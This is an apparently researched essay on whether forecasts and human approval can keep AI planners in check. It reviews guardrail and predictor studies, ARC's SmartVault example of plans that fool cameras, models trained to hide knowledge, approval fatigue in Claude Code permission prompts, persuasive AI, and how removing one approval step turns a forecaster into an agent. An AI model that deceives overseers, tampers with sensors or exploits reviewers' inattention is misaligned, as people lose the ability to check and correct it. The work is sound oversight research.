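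Much of the improvement in compliance did not require prediction. A reactive guardrail, which judges an action without forecasting its later consequences, reached 93 per cent compliance on both OS-Harm and WASP. SafePred's advantage over this guardrail was larger in task completion than in compliance. SafePred completed 35 per cent of tasks on OS-Harm and 97.6 per cent on WASP, while the guardrail completed 24 per cent and 76.2 per cent.

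The evidence on delayed harm is more limited. The published percentages imply that 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involved long-term risks. The agent complied on 41 of these without a guardrail and on all 44 with SafePred. It also complied on all 44 with a general safety prompt, but then completed only one task. The paper reports a 35 per cent completion rate for SafePred on these tasks, but its other figures imply 11 tasks, or 25 per cent, compared with ten without a guardrail.

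### Advice or a gate

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three conditions. In the first, the agent received no predictions. In the second, it could consult a predictor but didn't have to follow its advice. In the third, a gate blocked any proposed action whose predicted risk was too high, and the agent had to propose another, which the gate also checked.

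Each of four language models served as both the agent and its own predictor. The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, which tests whether agents follow rules on tools, files and private information. The household tasks came from IS-Bench, where a simulated robot must do chores safely, such as cleaning a fan. Each cell below gives the results with no prediction, with advice and with the gate. The digital scores run from 0 to 100, and the household figures are percentages of attempts.

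| Model | Digital safety score | Digital completion score | Household tasks completed safely | Household tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2 |
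| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0 |

The gate raised the digital safety score for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less of their digital work as a result. In the household tasks, the gate helped Gemini and seems to have hurt GLM. The changes for the other two models are too small to interpret. GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of safe completion in the household tasks was 5.5 percentage points lower in the advice condition than with no prediction. The predictor's forecasts can't have caused that difference, because the model never consulted the predictor in those tasks.

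The gate also required much more computation. On digital tasks, an average run used about 135,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) without prediction and about 850,000 with the gate, or 6.3 times as many. On household tasks, runs with the gate used about 3.2 times as many. This much extra computation may be acceptable for a few important decisions, but not for every action of an agent that works all day.

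The predictor's advice did little to improve safety. Agents consulted the predictor in 25 to 47 per cent of digital runs and usually changed their next action afterwards. But Zhao and colleagues recorded corrections from unsafe to safe in at most 20 per cent of the relevant cases. Advice lowered Qwen's safety score, whether the predictions came from Qwen itself or from either of two other models. Case records suggest that reassuring forecasts may be part of the problem. In one record, an agent prepared a compliance report, received a forecast of zero risk and filed the report. The evaluator then found that the agent had broken a rule on access to another case.

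### Risks the predictors missed

Zhao and colleagues separately tested how well seven models could predict, from recorded runs, whether the current action or a particular later action would break a safety rule. A model's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how many risky actions it caught. If five actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is right 95 per cent of the time but catches none of them. The useful measure is recall, the share of risky actions that the predictor flags.

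Several models had much lower recall for later actions than for the current one, even when their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Not every model declined, and some recovered at longer horizons. The test questions were harder than the board's in one respect, because the predictor had to predict what the agent would do next as well as whether it would be safe, while a board can give its forecaster the whole plan. But the board's horizon may be two years, and the longest forecasts in this test reached only the sixth action.

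Giving a predictor the full safety policy for a task, rather than more general rules, could also improve its recall.

### When damaged predictions still raise safety scores

Zhao and colleagues damaged the content of predictions in five ways to test whether agents used it. With Qwen, replacing each explanation with unrelated text raised the gate's digital safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 but cut completion from 82.4 to 71.9. They concluded that safety can improve even when agents don't properly use the predictions.

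That conclusion needs care because four of the five versions kept the predictor's original judgement about whether the action was risky. The gate could still act on that judgement, but the agent lost useful advice on what to do instead, which could explain why safety persisted and completion fell. With Gemini, three of these versions lowered both scores, so the explanations seem to have helped that model.

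The fifth version reversed the risk judgement, so the gate tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7, which left it few opportunities to break a rule. Comparing safety scores alone would therefore make the reversed predictor look better than the working one.

The researchers also ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and used the observed result instead of a prediction. This raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and slightly improved completion, but it did not make Qwen or GLM safer. All three still had violations, partly because checking one action doesn't guarantee that the agent will act safely later.

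In one household case, a correct warning did not prevent an unsafe action. An agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the predictor advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the strip had no usable switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The gate allowed the pour, and the task failed its safety check.

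The gate in these experiments was automatic, so the results don't test how a person would use the forecasts to decide whether to give permission. A person might have noticed that the power strip was still on, or might have relied on a zero-risk forecast as much as the agents did.

### Accurate forecasts that agents didn't use well

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) largely avoided inaccurate forecasts by giving nine models that process text and images an exact copy of their environment. Before acting in a game or a simulated robot task, a model could try an action in the copy and see what would happen.

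Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose by only one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-4o fell from 40 to 36 per cent. Average performance fell further when the researchers required agents to simulate actions before taking them. Agents also tended to do worse in runs with more simulations, though they may have simulated more because the task was difficult.

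The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and only the two newest OpenAI models in the test improved, so newer agents may use a simulator better. Zhao and colleagues' results with later models suggest that the difficulty remains, although the predictors in that study were less reliable than an exact copy.

Qian and colleagues found that agents often got stuck repeating actions or revising their plans without making progress. On a separate set of questions about images, agents mostly used simulations from a video model to confirm an answer they already had. If that answer was wrong, the simulation could make it look more plausible. The utility's board could make the same mistake by asking only for a forecast of the plan it already prefers. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing the results with what the agent can observe.

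## Is human permission a real check?

A board with honest, accurate forecasts can still permit a bad plan. The forecasts may leave out what the board most needs to know, or the members may have the information they need but not examine it closely. Research on the first problem is mostly theoretical. Researchers now have a fair amount of data on the second, from people reviewing what AI agents propose, and most of it is discouraging.

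### A plan that fools the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. A trained predictor predicts what the vault's camera will show next from its pictures so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted picture looks good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then finds the sequence of actions whose predicted picture would get the best rating.

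People can follow some of these plans, but others use so many parts of the building that nobody can tell what they do, so people have to judge them by the picture alone. A plan that leaves a fake diamond on the pedestal, or tampers with the camera while a thief walks out, would look perfect. Even careful people could approve it, and the predictor would have made no mistake, because the camera would show a diamond.

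The water utility's board would face the same problem if it chose plans by the pressure that loggers around the district were likely to record. A plan with 3,000 valve settings might keep water in the pipes beside the loggers while households had none, and the engineer would see only a long list of settings and a forecast of excellent readings.

More sensors would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent ones. But a stronger search might find a plan that fools every sensor. The researchers think it would be dangerous for people to have to keep adding cameras to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

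"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes asking the predictor what a plan would do. In its example, a camera watches a diamond on a pedestal. To predict what the camera will show after someone tampers with it, the predictor must in some sense take the tampering into account. If people could ask the predictor whether the diamond will still be there, and get a true answer, they could reject a bad plan without understanding how it worked. That would partly answer Yudkowsky's claim that people can't check the outputs of a strong planner.

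### What is true and what a person would believe

The reporter is the part of the system that answers such questions. It has access to the predictor's internal calculations and replies in ordinary language. Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to know what happened, and hope it also answered truthfully in cases people can't judge.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, the predictor might represent the vault as a list of positions and what occupies each one. The direct translator would find the diamond's position and report whether the diamond is in the vault or in a robber's bag. The human simulator reports what a person watching the predicted video would conclude.

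The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers on the training cases that people judged correctly. Any mistakes in the labels push training towards the human simulator, because it reproduces them. If people label 10,000 cases and get 50 wrong, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator matches 9,950. If the labels were perfect, the two would tie, and nobody knows which one training would produce.

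A board could be worse off with a human simulator than with no reporter. If the board asked whether every household will have water, the simulator would say yes whenever the logger readings would have convinced the engineers. The board might mistake that answer for a second source of evidence, when it only repeats the readings.

The Alignment Research Center's call for outside proposals, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, said "We don't know how to do direct translation". Its *ELK prize results* gives an honourable mention to a strategy based on pairs of worlds. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera to show the same picture. A human simulator must answer identically in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. This would count against the simplest human simulator. But a reporter could also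 earn the reward by varying its answers in some irrelevant way, and developers could rule that out only if someone knew which answers were right.

### Latent knowledge in 2026

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem was hard. The problem is still open. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) describes it in ARC's terms, as a choice between a direct translator and a human simulator. The method trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality, tells it which kind is checking its answers, and then asks it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. Whether that works depends on how the model generalizes beyond the best evaluator used in training, which is much the same concern ARC had.

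Other researchers look for knowledge inside the network. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, recovered correct answers from "quirky" models that gave wrong ones. The paper's method trains a second personality within the model to report what the main one leaves out. *MechELK* (2026), a preprint, claims to have identified hidden knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases where a model answered wrongly or evasively.

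Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built a public test of methods for uncovering knowledge that a model hides, described in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One family answered in ways that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. An AI auditor then tried to guess the hidden fact. Many methods beat simple baselines, and the most effective ones made the model continue an opening that the auditor wrote.

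These results are encouraging for an authoriser who suspects that a model is hiding an ordinary fact. They are weaker evidence about the SmartVault, because researchers needed to know the right answer to score each method, and in ARC's hard case nobody can check the answer. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, claims only a partial solution for LawZero's design, in which the system might withhold what it knows but people could trust its confident statements.

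### Clicking through permission prompts

An authoriser who receives all the relevant facts still has to read them. The largest dataset on whether people do so comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, which can ask its user for permission before it acts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests.

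If 97 commands in 100 are safe and useful, a careful user will approve 97 of them, so that figure alone doesn't show inattention. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect.

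Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent among those who met the command early in a session and about 5 per cent among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This decline fits what researchers call approval fatigue, in which people stop evaluating requests after approving many harmless ones. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the decline could reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

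Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, since about five testers in six approved the command even early in a session. They may have assumed that a well-known product wouldn't propose anything destructive. Researchers call this habit of deferring to machines automation bias. The testers may also have cared little about code that wasn't theirs. A developer whose own database was at risk would have more reason to read the prompt, but Anthropic's experiment doesn't show how much more often she would refuse.

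Many users outside the experiment seem to find the prompts a nuisance. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automatic review. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings and an AI model graded the harm.

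Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of single actions. Users see a plan before the work starts, when they are thinking about what they want, and it describes the work in terms they can compare with their aims. But they may have rejected plans because they wanted a different feature or a simpler design, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous or how many dangerous ones users approved. The figure is better evidence that people use plan approval to express preferences than that they use it to detect danger. The utility's board needs to do both, because it has to decide how much it minds an outage and notice if plan C would poison the water.

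Anthropic sells the product it studied and published these figures to justify changing it. An automatic reviewer had blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. On 14 August 2026, automatic review became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans, and on 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That could be sensible if such changes are rare enough for people to pay attention to each one, but the experiment provides little evidence that they would spot a bad one.

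### Trusting plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), an independent study, tested plan review more directly. In it, 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. All said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table shows results for the 63 people who could only watch.

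| Task | Experts' rating of the plan, out of 5 | Participants who trusted it | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change an alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79 and 94 per cent while the share of correct outcomes ranged from 0 to 98 per cent. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet nine in ten participants still trusted the plan. He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required.

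The trip to Japan failed for a different reason. Its plan was good, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and reading the plan couldn't have revealed that error. Letting people check each action raised the share of correct outcomes from 6 to 23 per cent. Approval before a plan runs and supervision while it runs therefore catch different errors, and a board that reviews only the plan will miss mistakes in carrying it out.

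Editing the plan raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent. On the alarm task, where the original plan was correct, success fell from 95 to 75 per cent among people who edited the plan but couldn't intervene later. Human involvement also made the work more mentally demanding and lowered people's confidence in the results.

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that was already old in 2025. Newer systems make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they probably also write more convincing plans. The participants earned a bonus of only £0.05 for each good plan or correct result, and no real money or travel depended on their choices. A utility's board has more at stake and more time, but its plans are also far longer than the steps for setting an alarm.

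*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found similar difficulties among people already familiar with AI agents. In the first experiment, 12 employees of a large technology firm used an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 12 attempts that finished, 10 produced a wrong answer. The agent displayed every step it took, but the participants found the record long and repetitive, and missed small errors that changed the result.

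The researchers then tried other displays. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements beside what the agent had done about each one. The researchers used these findings to build a new interface and tested it on 12 more people, who found errors faster but judged the answers hardly any more accurately. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The samples are too small for precise estimates, but the rise in confidence suggests that how well informed users feel may be a poor measure of an approval screen.

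People who accepted wrong answers in these experiments often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A board might approve a plan for the same reason if it had a sensible timetable and a full list of contractors. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), users typically looked at the final result and went back through the agent's steps only if something in the result seemed wrong. The agent's most common error was to describe one action and perform another, which users could not detect by reading the descriptions.

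### Deciding with a forecast in hand

People can make bad decisions even when they are given good predictions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. People sometimes follow bad advice. They can also reject good advice, especially after seeing an algorithm make a mistake, which He and colleagues discuss as algorithm aversion.

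People can easily make this second error with forecasts because a good forecast can look like a failure. If the forecaster gives plan B a 0.06 chance of supply failure, about one such plan in 17 should fail. One failure or ten successes would be weak evidence about whether 0.06 was right. But after one failure, a board may conclude that the forecaster is useless and ignore its next warning, or after ten successes it may stop asking where the numbers come from.

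One remedy is to make people think before they can approve. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

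Asking about assumptions worked best. It reduced overreliance, people's tendency to accept AI output that they should have rejected, without making the task feel more demanding. Doing both exercises had no clear added benefit and may have done harm. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that chose its review process by user satisfaction would probably pick the less effective exercise.

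For the pumping station, a question about assumptions might be "What must be true of the reservoir for this bypass to be safe?" Asking it could lead a board member to discover that the forecaster's records came mostly from districts with large reservoirs. The method depends on people knowing enough to recognise a doubtful assumption, and a writing task is very different from a valve schedule. But it takes little effort, and it gets people to consider something other than whether the plan reads well.

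### Explanations that persuade

Authorisers will usually want to know why a forecast is high or low, and the system that explains it may influence them more than the evidence justifies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on AI persuasion, covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The AI's instructions were to persuade by providing information.

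Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about something else. AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. They improved slightly, possibly by chance, and the AI still beat them. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Conversations with AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

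The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. People were very poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how much listeners felt the speaker had lied or made things up. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which surveys earlier experiments, likewise finds evidence that including many facts matters more than tailoring a message to its reader, though studies of tailoring conflict.

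Hackenburg and colleagues mention only as a concern that AI might persuade human auditors. Their participants were members of the public who had agreed to take online surveys, with no documents to check and no responsibility for the result. An engineer on the utility's board would know much more about pumps than most people know about a policy proposal. But knowledge helped only a little in the experiments. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed people and 5.4 points among better informed ones.

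The AI in these experiments was also trying to persuade, whereas a forecaster like Bengio's Predictor would have no incentive to win a vote. The greater danger comes from a plan generator that developers reward for winning the board's approval. The experiments suggest that making many plausible claims would help it win approval, whether or not the claims were true. An honest forecaster could have a milder version of the same effect. If it gives forty accurate reasons for a forecast of 0.02, the board may become more confident than the forecast justifies and have little time to think of considerations missing from the list.

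An authoriser therefore seems unlikely to stay fully independent of a system that both recommends a plan and explains it at length. Boards could limit the system's influence by having each member write down a judgement of the plan from the forecasts alone, before reading any explanation or hearing from colleagues. They could also cap the length of explanations, though a short explanation may omit the detail that would have exposed a flaw. A cap also wouldn't remove the influence, since the AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world even when limited to human length and speed.

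A second AI could argue against the plan, as the critics do in Drexler's open agency. Each participant in the persuasion experiments talked to only one side, so the results don't show whether opposing arguments would cancel out or whether the side with more claims would win.

### Fewer decisions, with more in each

Given this evidence, a board has good reason to vote less often. Suppose its members have 20 hours for a project. If they must approve 400 valve movements and purchases, they have three minutes for each, and by the fiftieth they may be approving by habit. If they vote on eight stages instead, they have two and a half hours for each. Automatic gates could then check the small steps within a stage, subject to the limits described earlier.

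Larger decisions are also risky because permission for a whole stage covers everything in it, including anything the members didn't notice, and a long plan has more places where they could miss a flaw. The participants who trusted the currency plan had only six plans to judge, so having few decisions to make doesn't by itself make people careful. Stages should probably end just before steps that nobody can undo, such as draining the reservoir. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) warns that as agents work more independently, they may return control to people only after consequential actions have begun. A vote at that point could prevent only further damage.

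Forecasts of specific harms would make each of these votes easier. A board member is unlikely to work out from 60 pages of valve settings that a hospital will lose pressure at night, but she would find it much harder to overlook a line giving that outcome a probability of 0.7. It would help if someone other than the plan generator's developers drew up the list of harms before seeing any plans, so that nobody could fit the list to a favoured plan. The board could also ask the forecaster for the most serious likely harm missing from the list.

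This is a reasonable inference from the experiments, but they didn't test it. Listing requirements helped people find errors, and questions about assumptions reduced overreliance, but none of the reviewers in these studies saw a probability for a named harm. The SmartVault example also shows the limits of such forecasts. The question has to be about the hospital's water rather than its gauge reading, and the answer has to come from something closer to a direct translator than a human simulator. For an important plan, the utility could run a short trial and send someone to turn on a tap. A trial can't reveal harms that appear only later, but it gives the board evidence that doesn't depend on the forecaster.

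Members also need time between hearing the case for a plan and voting on it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Few boards could wait that long, and the experiments don't show how much of the effect would fade in a week. But even a short delay would let members look up a claim or call the hospital. In a flood, the operator has only minutes to choose a valve, so the board can only decide in advance what the operator or the machine may do without asking.

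The utility could plant flaws in plans to test its own reviewers as well as AI critics, as long as someone withdraws each flawed plan before anyone acts on it. This test is easy to run when reviewers answer 50 prompts a day, but a board that votes eight times a year would need years to produce enough meaningful results. Voting less often gives members more time for each plan but makes it harder to learn whether they use it. Practice sessions would provide more cases, but members would know that their votes didn't affect anyone's water supply.

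## Can planning skill be kept apart from acting?

A board's vote protects a district only while the system that finds the plans can't carry them out itself. Keeping planning separate from acting could fail in three ways. Developers might be unable to produce a good planner without training it to act. A forecaster good enough to be useful might already contain most of what an agent needs. Or the separation might work but be so easy to undo that someone soon does.

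### Learning by acting

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2016) makes the best-known case that planners need to act in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern predicted that AI agents would beat tools that only give answers, partly because customers prefer agents and partly because agents would be more intelligent. The methods that teach a system to steer a robot can also teach it which part of an image to examine, how long to work on a problem, which records to learn from and which experiment to run next.

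Suppose the water utility wants to know how far it can close a valve before the hospital loses pressure. Settings run from 0 to 100, and each test shows whether the pressure holds. A system that learns from tests at random settings needs about 200 tests to narrow the limit to a range one unit wide. A system that chooses each test can halve the range every time, so it needs only seven. Narrowing the range to a tenth of a unit takes about 2,000 random tests or ten chosen ones.

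Every item on Gwern's list involves a choice, but few involve acting on the outside world. Language models learn from ordinary prediction training which parts of a text to draw on. A system that picks records from a fixed archive affects nothing beyond the archive. Even the valve tests don't require autonomy, because a tool can recommend tests for people to run, as Karnofsky argued. Gwern's argument therefore shows that a forecaster should be able to request data, but not that it must collect the data itself.

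A forecaster that asks for data still creates a risk if developers reward it for how well it predicts the results of the tests it chooses. It could then earn more reward by choosing tests that make the district easier to predict, such as permanently closing a valve. Consequence-invariant training avoids this, and a utility could keep that protection by having a separate program choose the tests.

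Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do at least as well as a tool, and better when acting helps. The proof shows that a good enough agent exists, but not that training would produce one. It also compares only performance, whereas the board cares about the harm an agent might do while learning when to hold back.

Gwern's point about gaps in human records is harder to answer. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work include few of them. The utility's records of 400 past pump replacements may include no case of someone draining the wrong main. A forecaster trained on those records could badly misjudge a plan that does this, and a machine plan generator, unlike an engineer, might propose one. Simulated failures and tests on spare equipment could fill some of the gaps.

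### What games and language models suggest

Game-playing systems provide the clearest evidence that practice helps. Gwern describes how AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero used no human games. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, report that its developers thought it played better as they removed human input. Chai and Railton call action a primary way of learning, because every action tests an expectation.

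These systems acted only inside a game, though, and their programmers had supplied its exact rules. A planner for the utility could also practise in a simulator, without operating real valves. The simulator would be much less accurate than the rules of Go, and training would reward plans that exploited its errors. But if developers trained the forecaster separately, any habits the planner learned would not affect the forecasts.

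Language models are a closer comparison, because developers train them to predict text before adding reinforcement learning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had raised a model's score on an American mathematics contest from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent. Later that year, Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that, with enough attempts at each problem, models without this training could solve at least as many problems as models with it. This suggests that prediction training had already supplied much of the skill, and that reinforcement learning mainly made the model more likely to use it on the first attempt.

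Researchers at Nvidia disagreed, reporting in the same year that longer reinforcement learning produced solutions the original model never reached. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning for agents that use tools, so practice may contribute more in 2026. Contest problems are also shorter and much easier to check than most plans.

A developer who wanted to avoid training for results could sample many plans from a purely predictive model and use the forecaster to rank them. This would recover some of the skill but require more computation, and it would work best where someone could check the top-ranked plan.

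### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Even if developers can train a planner without letting it act, planning and acting might share so much that the distinction means little. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves one connection between them by showing that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that observing the agent's choices is enough to recover that model.

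The theorem covers an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, at least two actions are available, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For some δ between 0 and 1, the agent's probability of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

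The recovery method asks the agent to choose between two options and infers from its choice which one is more likely to succeed. In a simplified example, the agent must start a pump 100 times, and the pump trips with probability 0.2 at each start. The agent can aim for "at most *k* trips" or "more than *k* trips", and its first action shows which it has picked. An agent that always picks the likelier option chooses "more than" for every *k* up to 19 and "at most" from 20 up. Dividing the switching point by the number of starts gives 20/100, the pump's true probability of tripping.

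If an agent achieves its goals only half as often as the best possible agent, it could make the wrong choice when the two options are nearly equal. In this example, that could happen only for values of *k* from 18 to 21, so an observer would still estimate a probability between 0.18 and 0.22. The observer doesn't need the network's parameters or any explanation from the agent.

In general, if an action leads to some result with probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate has an error of at most:

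√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P at 0.2, *n* at 101 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.06. With *n* at 1,001, it is at most 0.02. An agent that can reliably pursue longer sequences of sub-goals must therefore have a more accurate model. For rare events, however, the error can be large relative to the probability. If P is 0.001 and *n* is 101, the error can be as large as 0.005, which is five times P. A competent agent may therefore have learned little about the rare failures an authoriser most wants to know about.

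Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to environments that an agent can only partly observe.

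The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities. This fits MONA's design, in which the overseer supplies the foresight.

They suggest using the method to extract forecasts from an untrusted agent. The utility could then compare the agent's proposals with the model implied by the agent's choices. But the method queries one transition at a time, and a district with 40 valves, each open or shut, has about a trillion states. The method also recovers the environment's true probabilities only if the agent is competent and chooses as it normally would. An agent with a reason to mislead might choose differently if it recognised the test.

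The theorem shows that an agent that acts well enough must have a predictive model. It doesn't show that a good predictor must act or have goals. For example, a printed table of what each valve does is a world model, but it doesn't act. Nor does the theorem show that an agent uses its model to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. But a computer given the table and a goal can work out what to do, so a forecaster supplies one of the two main ingredients of an agent.

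### Look-ahead inside networks

Some networks also plan without a planning program around them. Bush and colleagues (2025), cited by Richens and colleagues, studied an agent that had learned by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The agent had no built-in search procedure. Bush and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict from its internal activity where it would later push the boxes. When they altered that activity, the agent carried out the altered plan.

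Jenner and colleagues (2024) found something similar in the network behind Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. In selected difficult positions, a classifier using the network's activity from a single pass identified the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

Developers therefore can't rule out planning in a forecaster by leaving out search code. Both networks learned to plan while being trained to win, so they don't show how often training for prediction leads to planning. It plausibly could, because looking ahead would also help a network predict a chess master's moves. Such a network would be able to plan, but its training wouldn't have rewarded it for making White win. To check that planning affected only the relevant forecasts, researchers would have to alter the network's planning activity, as Bush and colleagues did, and see whether unrelated forecasts changed.

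### The loop that turns a forecaster into an agent

Someone who has an honest forecaster and wants an agent needs only a short program:

1. The plan generator proposes 1,000 plans for reaching the goal.
2. The forecaster estimates the consequences of each plan.
3. A formula scores the forecasts and picks the plan with the highest score.
4. The authoriser permits the plan or refuses it.
5. The executor carries out the plan, and the program returns to step 1 with a description of the new situation.

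With step 4, this is the design the utility's board uses. Without it, the whole program is an agent, because it chooses its actions for their effects. The forecaster is the same in both cases and may remain honest, with no stake in the result. Removing step 4 requires no training and perhaps a change to one line of code. Bengio's plan uses the same property to build agents on the Predictor, with a safety test in the loop.

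The agent's capability would depend on the other parts. Qian and colleagues found that agents gained little from an exact simulator, but those agents had to decide when to use it and how to interpret the results. The loop avoids that problem because ordinary code compares all 1,000 forecasts. It would still perform worse if the generator were weak or the forecaster overrated some plans.

The system might even recommend the change itself. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is itself an unusually effective resource for a person who asks it for the best plan. At the utility, the plan with the highest score might be to connect the system to the valves and let it adjust them every minute. The recommendation could be honest and correct for the stated goal. The board would have to recognise that accepting it meant giving up its later votes.

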